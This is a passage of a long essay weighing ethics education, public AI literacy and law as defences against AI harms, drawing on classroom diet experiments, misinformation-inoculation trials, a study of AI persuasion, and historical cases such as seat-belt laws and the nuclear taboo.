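In an earlier review, also called *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found only four studies that directly tested whether ethics classes change behaviour. Two measured honesty in laboratories and two measured donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect, but he thought the research too limited for a firm conclusion.

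For the 2020 experiment, Schwitzgebel worked with Cokelet and Singer, a famous advocate of vegetarianism. Cokelet and Singer predicted that students who studied the ethics of eating meat would buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable change. The participants were 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week in 2017, about half the discussion groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that eating meat is unethical, and debated it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute film that included footage of factory farms. The other groups read and debated an article by Singer on giving to charity.

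About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for the 495 students who had paid with their identity cards. The students did not know that anyone would look at their receipts, so they had no reason to change what they bought to please the researchers. The main comparison covered purchases of at least $4.99, to exclude most snacks and drinks. Contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction, the share of these purchases with meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat, while it stayed at 52% in the charity group.

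The experiment had some weaknesses. The teaching assistants volunteered for their topics, and all those who taught the meat classes were vegetarians. The researchers could not fully randomise the groups, and they did not register their analysis of the receipts in advance because they did not know what the data would look like. They also sent every student a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant, but only a third used it, and the share who bought a vegetarian or vegan item was 10% in both groups.

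They repeated the experiment in 2019 with 730 students and with teaching assistants whose diets varied. This time all the students read Rachels, and about half also saw the film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, whether or not students had seen the film. Opinions shifted even among students whose teaching assistants had said they ate meat. But the researchers could match receipts to only 113 of the students, whom they compared with 226 students outside the courses.

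In their 2023 paper, Schwitzgebel and his co-authors describe a similar test that Jalil and colleagues ran with ten economics classes at Occidental College in California. Half the classes had a lesson of about 55 minutes on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. The others heard about economic inequality. The table gives the share of purchases that contained meat in each of the three studies. The two Riverside rows cover purchases of at least $4.99, and the Occidental row covers lunches and dinners.

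| Study | Students with purchase records | Taught about meat | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2020) | 495 | 52% before, 45% after | 52% before and after |
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) | 113 taught, 226 not | 51% before, 42% after | No change |
| Jalil and colleagues (2020) | 215 | 58% before, 54% after, then back to about 58% by the end of the year | 65–67% throughout |

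Three studies with the same pattern are good evidence that a single class can change what some people do. How long the change lasts is less clear. The effect in the first Riverside study seems to have lasted at least several weeks. Only Jalil and colleagues followed students for an academic year, and by the end the effect had nearly disappeared. The Riverside researchers had hoped to look for effects over a year or longer, but the pandemic prevented this.

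A Riverside discussion class was about as long as a typical embedded module, so these results are some of the best evidence on what such a module could achieve. But lunch is an unusually easy behaviour for a teacher to change. Students choose what to eat several times a week, and choosing a vegetarian dish requires little sacrifice. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also chose the topic because most philosophers who write about it agree that the typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat, so they knew which way good reflection should move the students. Teachers of AI ethics often have no such agreement. After a good class about the widow who wants a copy of her husband's voice, some engineers might be more willing to sell her one and others less.

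The charity groups' results suggest that ethics teaching may work less well when it demands more of students. Singer's article argued that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life. On a scale from −3 to +3, students who had studied the article scored −0.33 on whether they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries, while those who had studied the ethics of eating meat scored 0.04. The researchers suggest that the charity students may have reacted against the challenge or had a clearer idea of how much they would have to give up. Either would be a problem for a course that asks engineers to risk a promotion.

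### Do ethics professors behave better?

In a series of studies, Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust tested whether years of ethics have a larger effect than an hour by comparing professional ethicists with other professors. The ethicists behaved no better on a long list of measures, including gifts to charity, blood donation, replies to students' emails, rudeness at conferences, stolen library books and how often they contacted their mothers. The same was true of ethicists in 1930s Germany when the studies compared which professors had joined the Nazi party.

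The results on meat are closest to the classroom experiments. Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but reported eating it about as often. Years of study may therefore have changed their opinions without changing their diets. But this was a comparison of existing groups rather than an experiment. People who find it hard to behave well may be drawn to ethics, in which case studying it could have improved their behavior without making it better than average.

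Vallor would also reply that people acquire virtues by practice, as they learn a musical instrument, according to the tradition she follows, and that ethicists mostly practise writing about ethics. Leo XIV's educational alliance would also go well beyond a university course. Neither the study of professors nor the experiments with students tested this kind of moral education, which starts in childhood and takes years, so they are not evidence for or against the claim that it works.

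### Why good intentions may fail at work

A student who decides to eat less meat can start at the next meal, but an engineer who decides that a voice-cloning tool needs a consent check usually has to persuade her manager, who controls the release date and the budget. If the manager says no, she can give in, resign, or report the company and risk being fired.

Something like this seems to have happened at Volkswagen. McNamara and colleagues report that software engineers there objected to the cheating software but did not take their concerns to the authorities. The company had paid $30 billion by 2017, and researchers estimated that the extra pollution had caused 59 early deaths in the United States alone. These engineers could already recognise an ethical problem, which is one of the main skills an ethics course tries to teach. A course might have given some of them the courage to go to a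 regulator, but their managers would still have decided whether to sell the cars.

The organisation of a company can also weaken people's sense of responsibility. McNamara and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Susan Harrington, which found that codes of conduct did little to prevent computer misuse by information systems employees and that denial of responsibility had a larger effect. Such denial is easy when one engineer collects the recordings, another trains the model and a third designs the sign-up page. A teacher can warn students about this, but the company could address it more directly by naming the person who must approve the release.

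*Testing an active intervention* similarly suggests that changing the institutions where scientists work may be a better way to improve research ethics than trying to reform individuals, which is what most attempts have done. In a technology company, those changes might include protecting employees who report problems or giving ethics staff the power to stop a product. Education would still matter, because neither measure works unless somebody notices the problem and speaks up.

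### What a convincing study would measure

A convincing study would randomly assign engineers to ethics teaching or to an equally long course on another subject. Researchers would then use workplace records to track behaviour over several years, such as adding safeguards, reporting faults or objecting to a release. They would also need to record how much authority each engineer had, to distinguish an engineer who missed a problem from one who noticed it but was overruled.

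A study of engineers' ethical decisions would have to be large. For their follow-up, Schwitzgebel and colleagues had planned on about 6,800 purchases by 243 students, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in meat purchases from 28% to 25%. Students buy lunch several times a week, but an engineer may face a serious ethical decision only once or twice a year. At two a year, 3,400 engineers would be needed to produce 6,800 decisions in one year.

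Nobody appears to have run a study that directly measures whether teaching ethics changes how engineers behave. Schwitzgebel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, as far as they knew, the only published experiments to measure directly how university philosophy teaching affects life outside the classroom were about eating meat.

A university with embedded ethics modules could run a cheaper version by giving the modules to a random half of its discussion groups. Several months later, examiners who did not know which students had taken the modules would inspect everyone's final projects. If the project was an app that recorded speech, the examiners could count how many of the apps asked for permission before recording. This would measure what students built rather than what they said they would build, though it would not show how they would behave under pressure from a manager.

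## Can educating the public protect a society from AI?

Teaching the public is a more direct defence than teaching engineers, because the person who answers a scam call that uses a cloned voice decides whether to send the money. Pope Leo XIV wants schools and families to form character, but most official programmes aim to teach AI literacy.

### What governments require and recommend

The European Union has made AI literacy a legal duty for organisations that supply AI systems or use them in their work. The original wording of Article 4 of its AI Act, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

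The EU weakened this duty in July 2026 with a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires organisations only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators explained that a stringent duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular. They also told the European Commission to publish practical examples of compliance. The learning platform AI Campus welcomed the change in *EU AI Act* (2026) because Article 4 had at least survived.

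Neither version would have helped the mother in California, even if she had lived in Europe. Article 4 covers people who operate AI systems on an organisation's behalf, so a bank has to train the clerk who uses its fraud-detection software, but not the customer who is about to wire money to a criminal.

Schools reach more of the public. The OECD and the European Commission released a draft AI literacy framework for them in May 2025, according to Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. According to Digital Watch's *EU and OECD launch AI literacy framework for schools*, it has 19 competences and four dimensions: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. UNESCO published two frameworks in 2024, with 12 competencies for students and 15 for teachers. Both combine practical skill with moral education, including ethics and a "human-centred mindset", but governments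 don't have to adopt any of the three frameworks.

China has gone further. Since September 2025, the city of Beijing has required its primary and secondary schools to teach at least eight hours of AI lessons a year. Under national guidance issued the same year, primary schools should not let pupils use open-ended text and image generators on their own.

The OECD's PISA programme, which compares 15-year-olds across countries, will add a test of media and AI literacy in 2029 that may eventually show what pupils have learned. Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy* explains that pupils will work in simulated social media and generative AI tools, which should reveal more than a questionnaire about their confidence. But a country could score well because of its teaching, its wealth or its pupils' experience at home. A single round of scores won't separate these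 causes, so trials are needed to find out whether a lesson protects anyone.

### How inoculation works

The lessons with the largest body of trials teach people to resist misinformation. *Psychological inoculation*, or *prebunking*, prepares people for manipulation before they meet it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. The method is described by Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. A lesson on cloned voices that followed it might go like this:

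1. The teacher warns parents that criminals copy relatives' voices, so that they feel at risk and want to defend themselves.
2. The parents hear a weakened dose of the fraud, such as a cartoon character who sobs down the phone and demands money within the hour.
3. The teacher points out the tricks (the panic, the deadline and the demand for secrecy) and explains how to answer each one.
4. When a real call comes weeks later, the parents remember the lesson and recognise the tricks.

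Some inoculations prepare people for one false claim. Others teach a manipulation technique, such as emotional language, in the hope that people will recognise it on any subject. For example, over a million people have played Bad News, an online game in which players pretend to spread misinformation and win followers by using six common techniques.

Short videos can reach even more people. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five of them in six randomised studies with 6,464 people and a field study on YouTube with 22,632. The videos made people better at recognising manipulation techniques and at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content.

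### How quickly the effect fades

Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people to test how long inoculation lasts. In one, participants saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about the human causes of global warming. People with no preparation lowered their estimate of the scientific consensus from 84% to 80%. Those who had first read an inoculation message raised theirs from 85% to 92%.

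The table gives the effects as *d*, the difference between the taught and untaught groups divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The experiments measured different outcomes, so each row is better for following one method over time than for comparing methods.

| Method | Straight after | 8 or 9 days later | 29 days later | 29 days later, with a reminder |
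|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days. The video's effect seems to have lasted better, but its viewers had taken a test afterward, which can itself work as a reminder.

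How long the protection lasted depended mainly on how much people remembered. A second video that repeated how to spot the trick strengthened the effect, while one that only reminded viewers of the threat made little difference. This finding fits poorly with Jonas's heuristics of fear, at least as a guide to short lessons, because frightening people again did not make them more motivated to defend themselves.

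Maertens and colleagues warn against taking the comparison with vaccines too literally, since psychological inoculation protects people less well and wears off sooner than vaccines do. The American Psychological Association is a little more optimistic, and its *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports effects that last at least a week, and three months or more with brief reminders. Even so, without continued reminders, a lesson at school would do little for someone who gets the call at sixty.

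### More discerning or only more suspicious?

A lesson can appear to work because it has made people more suspicious of everything. Suppose a parent receives ten genuine calls from relatives in trouble and ten fraudulent calls that use cloned voices. Before the lesson, she believes nine of the genuine calls and five of the fraudulent ones. Afterwards, she believes seven and three. She avoids two more frauds but also hangs up on two more relatives who need her, and she is no better at telling the calls apart. If she had still believed nine of the genuine calls and only three of the fraudulent ones, she would have become more discerning.

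Many early studies of Bad News could not tell these outcomes apart, because they used average ratings and sometimes only ratings of false headlines. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed the data with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to distinguish true headlines from false ones from their general readiness to say "false". In all but two cases, the game had made players more suspicious without making them more discerning.

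*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) then examined the two exceptions. In the first study, the researchers had written the false headlines themselves, while the true ones were so well known that players rated them near the top of the scale before the game. In the second, 1,002 people in India showed a medium-sized improvement (*d* = 0.45), but they had all rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set might have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian adults and swapped the two sets for about half of them, the improvement almost disappeared (*d* = 0.04).

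Supporters of inoculation have since published a larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026). They applied the same theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos consistently made people better at telling reliable information from misinformation. Two of the researchers, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, had worked on the videos that Roozenbeek and colleagues tested, but that is no reason to dismiss the result.

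The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. An experiment with 150 people can easily miss a very small effect that data from 37,025 people would reveal, and some of the experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues list found significant improvements in discrimination of between 0.06 and 0.19. The trial *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* also found an effect of about 0.11, but only for false statements in favour of delaying climate action. Short inoculations most likely make people slightly more discerning and often more suspicious.

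Seabrooke and colleagues point out that most people see far more true news than false, so a lesson that makes them doubt everything could do more harm than good. The same applies to phone calls, since most calls from a daughter's number really are from her.

People also have to use the skill when nobody has asked them to. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who had learned about emotional manipulation would notice it and disengage while scrolling. The inoculation had only limited success. Using the skill is probably even harder during a cloned-voice call, because the parent is frightened and has minutes to decide.

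### Longer courses and lessons about AI

More teaching seems to help people recognize misinformation. *Countering Misinformation Early*, by Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, reports on a four-month course about health misinformation, run with a state agency in Bihar, India. In a trial covering 13,500 students in 583 villages, those who took the course became better at telling true information from false, and the improvement was still there four months after the course ended. Their parents became more discerning too. An hour of teaching seems to be too little. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, which reports an earlier trial with 1,224 people, found no average improvement from a single in-person lesson before India's 2019 election.

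There is much less evidence about AI literacy. In 2025 Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru tested whether a short lesson could stop high-school students from relying too much on ChatGPT. Some students read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, and then all of them solved maths puzzles with its suggestions, half of which were wrong. Students accepted the wrong suggestions about 52% of the time. The lesson did not significantly reduce this, but it made students reject more of the correct suggestions. Bad News had the same problem, although this experiment was small and the lesson was only a page of reading.

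Training people to spot synthetic media has had slightly better results. Katie Gray and colleagues, also in 2025, gave people five minutes of training on the flaws that AI leaves in pictures of faces, such as odd hairlines or the wrong number of teeth. People with ordinary skill at recognising faces identified 31% of the fakes without training and 51% with it. This is a large improvement, but 51% is only about as good as chance. The training also relies on flaws that developers are trying to remove, so it may go out of date sooner than a lesson about deadlines and secrecy.

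### When the persuader is better than any human

Most of these lessons prepare people for messages that humans wrote in advance, but a chatbot can answer each objection as it comes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations.

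In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The discussions lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed participants' ratings, compared with the change among people who chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

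| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped to choose the subjects, had prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense, and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. They improved by a point, which was not statistically significant. In the fourth experiment, either an AI or a professional canvasser asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

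The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can produce. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, the models made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

This weakens the case for education as a defence. A lesson about emotional language would not address the models' main strength, and nobody can check a claim every 23 seconds, roughly the rate in a conversation of median length. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the partner had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems than on audiences.

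However, the experiments did not test education directly, because the researchers coached the persuaders and taught the audience nothing. Knowledge may help, since the AI models' lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The persuasion also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a company or campaign can have its chatbot talk to the same person every week at little cost, while a school would struggle to repeat its lessons as often.

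The more promising lessons may be ones that don't require people to detect anything. A family safe word works even if a cloned voice is perfect, because the parent doesn't have to judge the voice. Similarly, a voter could make it a habit never to decide anything while talking to a chatbot, and to check a second source the next day. Few trials have tested habits like these against AI, so whether they work still needs to be studied.

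### The average person and the least scrupulous one

A small improvement can be worth a lot when many people are at risk. Suppose criminals target 10 million people with a scam, and lessons cut the share who fall for it from 2% to 1.6%, or from 200,000 victims to 160,000. If each victim would have lost $5,400, as the mother in California did, the lessons save $216 million. At $10 a person they would cost $100 million, so they would save more than they cost even if the effect halved within the year.

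The criminals may respond, of course. If AI makes calls cheap enough, they can target 12.5 million people instead and find 200,000 victims again.

The same lessons do nothing to prevent a harm that one determined person can cause. If an AI system could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and one person in a million wanted to try, a population of 10 million would include ten such people. Teaching everyone to recognise AI's errors and manipulation would leave all ten as willing as before, and might make them better at using the system. If moral education were as effective as the scam lessons and reduced their number by a fifth, eight would still want to try, and only one would have to succeed to cause the harm.

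Education generally reduces harms that depend on how the average person behaves, but not harms that depend on the least scrupulous person. Scams, over-reliance on chatbots and the spread of rumours mostly depend on average behaviour. A home-made virus depends on the least scrupulous person, and so do fake nude images, since a victim cannot prevent them by being better informed. The EU seems to have recognised this difference in the case of fake nude images. The regulation that softened the duty to teach AI literacy also banned AI systems made to produce such images without the person's consent.

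Some harms depend on the least careful person. If a hacker needs only one employee to open a false message, and each of a company's 100 employees has a 2% chance of doing so, the hacker has an 87% chance of getting in. Training that lowers each employee's chance to 1.6% lowers the hacker's chance only to 80%. The company would do better to design its systems so that one mistake doesn't let anyone in.

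Education can help indirectly with the dangerous cases. A clerk at a laboratory supplier who has learned to recognize suspicious orders may stop someone whom no lesson would have deterred. But this works only if the clerk has the authority to refuse the order and the buyer has to use a supplier that checks.

### Does teaching individuals draw support away from changing the system?

A policy of educating the public might do harm even if the lessons work. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, argue that behavioural scientists have spent too much effort on changing individuals (the i-frame) and too little on changing the systems in which individuals act (the s-frame). Both had long believed in the individual approach. They now think its results are disappointing and, more importantly, that it draws attention and support away from taxes, regulation and other systemic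 changes. Companies that oppose regulation have an interest in encouraging this focus on individuals. For example, a bank that wants to avoid refunding victims of voice-cloning scams could pay for a campaign about safe words and then blame customers who had not agreed on one.

The journal published dozens of replies alongside the article. Many supported it, but others thought the worry was overstated, including Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the individual approach in their book *Nudge*. Another critic, who had led such work for over a decade, said it was never meant to replace traditional policy and that practitioners had tried to build behavioural research into existing policies. He also accused Chater and Loewenstein of using evidence selectively. Others agreed that the individual approach had failed, but doubted that behavioural science had much to offer the systemic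 approach either.

The critics are right that education and regulation can work together. A rule that makes banks delay large transfers works better if customers know what to do with the extra time, and the EU changed its literacy duty and banned a type of AI system in the same law. But some experimental evidence supports the worry that education could reduce support for regulation. In 2019 Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho reported that people became less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the mild measure would achieve. A government that teaches families to use a safe word could likewise tell them how many people would still lose their money, which is 160,000 in the example above.

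## Do values lead laws, or follow them?

The carbon-tax experiment suggests that support for a law can shift within minutes, at least on a questionnaire. The values-first view depends on lasting changes and is testable against history. If values have to come first, countries that regulated something successfully should have changed their values beforehand, and quickly enough for the change to be worth waiting for.

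### How fast values change

A society's values can change because adults change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different values replace them. The second process is slow. Suppose 30% of adults hold some value, a new curriculum raises this to 70% among pupils who start school at six, and nobody changes their mind after 18. The first of these pupils become adults 12 years later. If adult life lasts 60 years, people taught the new curriculum then replace a sixtieth of the adult population each year. The share of adults who hold the value reaches 50% after another 30 years, which is 42 years after the curriculum began.

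The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that basic values change mainly in this second way. He first made the case in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), using surveys that asked people in six countries to rank national goals. "Materialists" put order and stable prices first, while "postmaterialists" preferred free speech and a greater say in government. Inglehart (2007) attributed the difference to the conditions in which people grew up, since those who were secure as children could take order and stable prices for granted. Materialists heavily outnumbered postmaterialists in western Europe in the early 1970s, but the two groups were roughly level about 35 years later.

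In this account, prosperity comes first, then a change in values, then a change in politics, and no school or church planned the change in values. The account may also underestimate how much adults' values change. *Valores postmaterialistas y aprendizaje político adulto* (2012), which covers a longer period than Inglehart's original data, found that people within each generation also became more postmaterialist as Europe grew richer.

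Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested directly whether adults change their minds. They used the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years, and compared two models of how a person answers a question:

- *Active updating*: the answer is the person's previous answer plus the effect of anything new, or y(t) = y(t−1) + v(t). A change carries over into later answers.
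- *Settled dispositions*: the answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a temporary influence, or y(t) = U + v(t). A change tends to disappear by the next interview.

One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer in the second interview. If all of these changes were temporary, about half of the 257 would have given an answer that was unusual for them in the first interview and the other half in the second, so about 129 people should have kept their second answer in the third interview. The actual number was 147, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seemed to have changed their minds for good.

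Kiley and Vaisey repeated this for 183 questions and scales. About 40% of these showed no lasting change, and no more than 5% of the sample seemed to change permanently on any of them. On political ideology, the signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30. The six questions on gay rights were an exception, probably because the subject was so prominent at the time.

Their method would have missed a change in which everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, as after a very successful moral campaign. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used a different method that could detect such a shift. They analysed 536 combinations of question and survey panel. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%. Most were compatible with no change in the average answer over four years.

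*Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running surveys and found that people change lastingly as they age, but that these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Moral education for adults is therefore not hopeless, but a government should not count on it to transform a population within a four-year parliamentary term.

### Laws that changed habits

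Seat belt laws are the clearest case of law succeeding where persuasion had failed. In 1974, Leon Robertson and colleagues published an experiment in an American community where two television cables served different households. For nine months, they showed seat belt messages on only one cable while observers recorded which drivers wore belts. The messages had no measurable effect.

Britain's long "Clunk Click" television campaign may have done better, but by 1982 only about 40% of people in front seats wore belts. Parliament made front belts compulsory from 31 January 1983, and use quickly rose above 90%. In the United States, about 14% of people wore belts in 1984, when New York passed the first state law. By 1987, after many other states had followed, about 42% did, and now more than 90% do.

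Many of these laws came before public approval. In a 1984 Gallup poll, 65% of Americans opposed compulsory seat belt use. In Massachusetts, that opposition led voters to repeal the state's law in 1986, and the legislature did not pass another until 1994. A law can come before public support, but in a democracy voters can still overturn it, which fits Tyler's finding that people's acceptance of authority matters.

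Education worked better when it came with enforcement. In 1993, North Carolina's "Click It or Ticket" campaign combined publicity with police checks, and seat belt use rose from 65% to 81%.

A supporter of the values-first view could reply that seat-belt laws changed a habit rather than a value, because drivers already wanted to survive a crash. This is true, but it also means that these laws, like those on food and aircraft, could build on values people already had.

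Smoking bans are a more even mixture of values leading and laws leading. Britain's Royal College of Physicians warned of the dangers of smoking in 1962, and the US Surgeon General did in 1964. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. During those 40 years smoking became less common and less respectable in many countries. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 42% in 1965 to about 21% in 2004. But legislators had also taxed tobacco and restricted its advertising, so the change that preceded the Irish ban was not purely moral.

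The ban then changed opinion further. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers before the ban and again about a year later. The share who supported a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%, even though the ban restricted them. Attitudes changed much less among smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such ban yet.

Same-sex marriage shows how a court can affect people's beliefs about one another. Gallup found that support among Americans rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in the spring of 2015, just before the Supreme Court established a national right to marry, so values led the law in this case. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) reports an experiment in which telling participants that a favourable ruling was likely raised both their own support and their estimate of other people's. But when the researchers surveyed 1,063 people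 five times around the real decision, only the estimate of other people's support rose.

Right after the ruling, perceived support jumped by twice as much as personal support had grown over the previous 15 years, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*. The jump appeared among both liberals and conservatives. Such a change can matter even if nobody's conscience improves, because people often do what they think others expect. An engineer who believes that her colleagues all regard a consent check as normal may add one without caring much about it herself.

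Studies over longer periods found effects on personal attitudes too, but in both directions. Massachusetts had allowed same-sex marriage in 2004, and another 34 states and Washington, DC, followed before the ruling. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* reports that bias fell more sharply in states that had passed their own laws. In some states that had not, attitudes became more hostile after the national ruling. The researchers suggested that people may react against a law that seems imposed from outside, and concluded that "attitudes and legislation may be mutually reinforcing" (quoted in Courthouse News). States that legislated early may have been changing faster for other reasons, so the comparison does not prove that their laws caused the difference. There is also some evidence of a reaction abroad. *Homonegative attitudes after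 Obergefell v. Hodges* (Turnbull-Dugarte, 2020) found that attitudes in Israel became more negative after news of the American ruling.

### Norms that restrained a technology

Supporters of the values-first view can point to nuclear weapons, which no government has used in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation explains only part of this, because the United States also held back against enemies without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam. She compared American decisions in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1945 American leaders had few moral doubts about using the bomb. By the early 1950s some resented being constrained by public revulsion. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wanted to break down a distinction he considered false between nuclear and other weapons. By 1991, in Tannenwald's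 account, officials hardly considered using nuclear weapons.

The taboo therefore took decades to develop. Tannenwald attributes it to protest movements, diplomacy by countries without nuclear weapons, Soviet propaganda, and leaders' own doubts. Treaties came after the first signs of the taboo and strengthened it. The 1963 test ban ended above-ground testing by most signatories, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty limited who could have nuclear weapons. Both treated these weapons as a special class, though neither prohibited their use. A treaty prohibiting their use came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

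Some scholars doubt that this is a taboo. T. V. Paul calls it a tradition, which leaders keep partly to protect their reputations. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that most Americans would approve of a nuclear attack on Iranian civilians if it saved the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. If the public is that willing, the restraint probably depends more on the habits of leaders and officials than on widely shared values. The taboo also applied only to using nuclear weapons, and the world's stockpiles grew to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s.

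Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations inherit. The norm against it came before a practical method. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention banned it in 1997 for countries that ratified the treaty. Scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, in 2012. At a summit in Washington in 2015, the organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to use the tool to make babies before there was broad public agreement and evidence of safety.

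In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. That same week he and his colleagues published a list of ethical principles for such work in *The CRISPR Journal*, which later retracted it. China's 2003 guidelines forbade the procedure but set no specific penalties. In 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

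Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, and few if any followed his example. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, and none explicitly permitted them. So the norm restrained almost everyone, but He was determined to ignore it, and his breach led to a stronger law. The norm is still under pressure. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

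Both norms had the advantage that few people were able to break them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and making an edited baby takes a fertility clinic and skilled staff. Many uses of AI lack such barriers, including voice cloning, which anyone with a laptop can do.

### Which came first

The cases do not all run in the same direction.

| Case | Order of events | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Postmaterialism in western Europe | Prosperity, then values, then politics | About 35 years |
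| Seat belts in Britain | Law, then habit | 24 years from the modern belt (1959) to the law, then weeks or months |
| Smoking in Irish pubs | Health warnings and new attitudes, then law, then further change in attitudes | About 40 years to the ban, then about a year |
| Same-sex marriage in the United States | Values, then law, then beliefs about other people's views | 19 years from 27% to 60% support, then an immediate change |
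| Nuclear non-use | First signs of a norm, then treaties and norm together | Several decades |
| Germline editing | Norm and some laws, then a breach, then stronger law | Six years from CRISPR to the breach, then about two years |

Values changed before the law on same-sex marriage and after it on seat belts. In most of the other cases, values and law strengthened each other. The seat belt case alone is enough to reject the claim that values *must* come first. The six cases do not show how often law can lead, because they are few and people tend to remember cases in which a law or norm worked.

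Both approaches have had failures. Prohibition in the United States roughly followed the sequence that the values-first view recommends. By 1901, campaigners had persuaded every state to require lessons against alcohol, and many of the pupils who took them were adults when Prohibition began in 1920. Drinking fell at first, but smuggling and illegal bars spread, and the country repealed the ban in 1933. Decades of moral teaching had helped win support for the law but were not enough to keep it in force.

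A norm without enforcement can collapse much faster. In September 1939 President Roosevelt appealed to the warring countries not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Within a few years Britain and Germany were bombing each other's cities.

### Can either keep up with AI?

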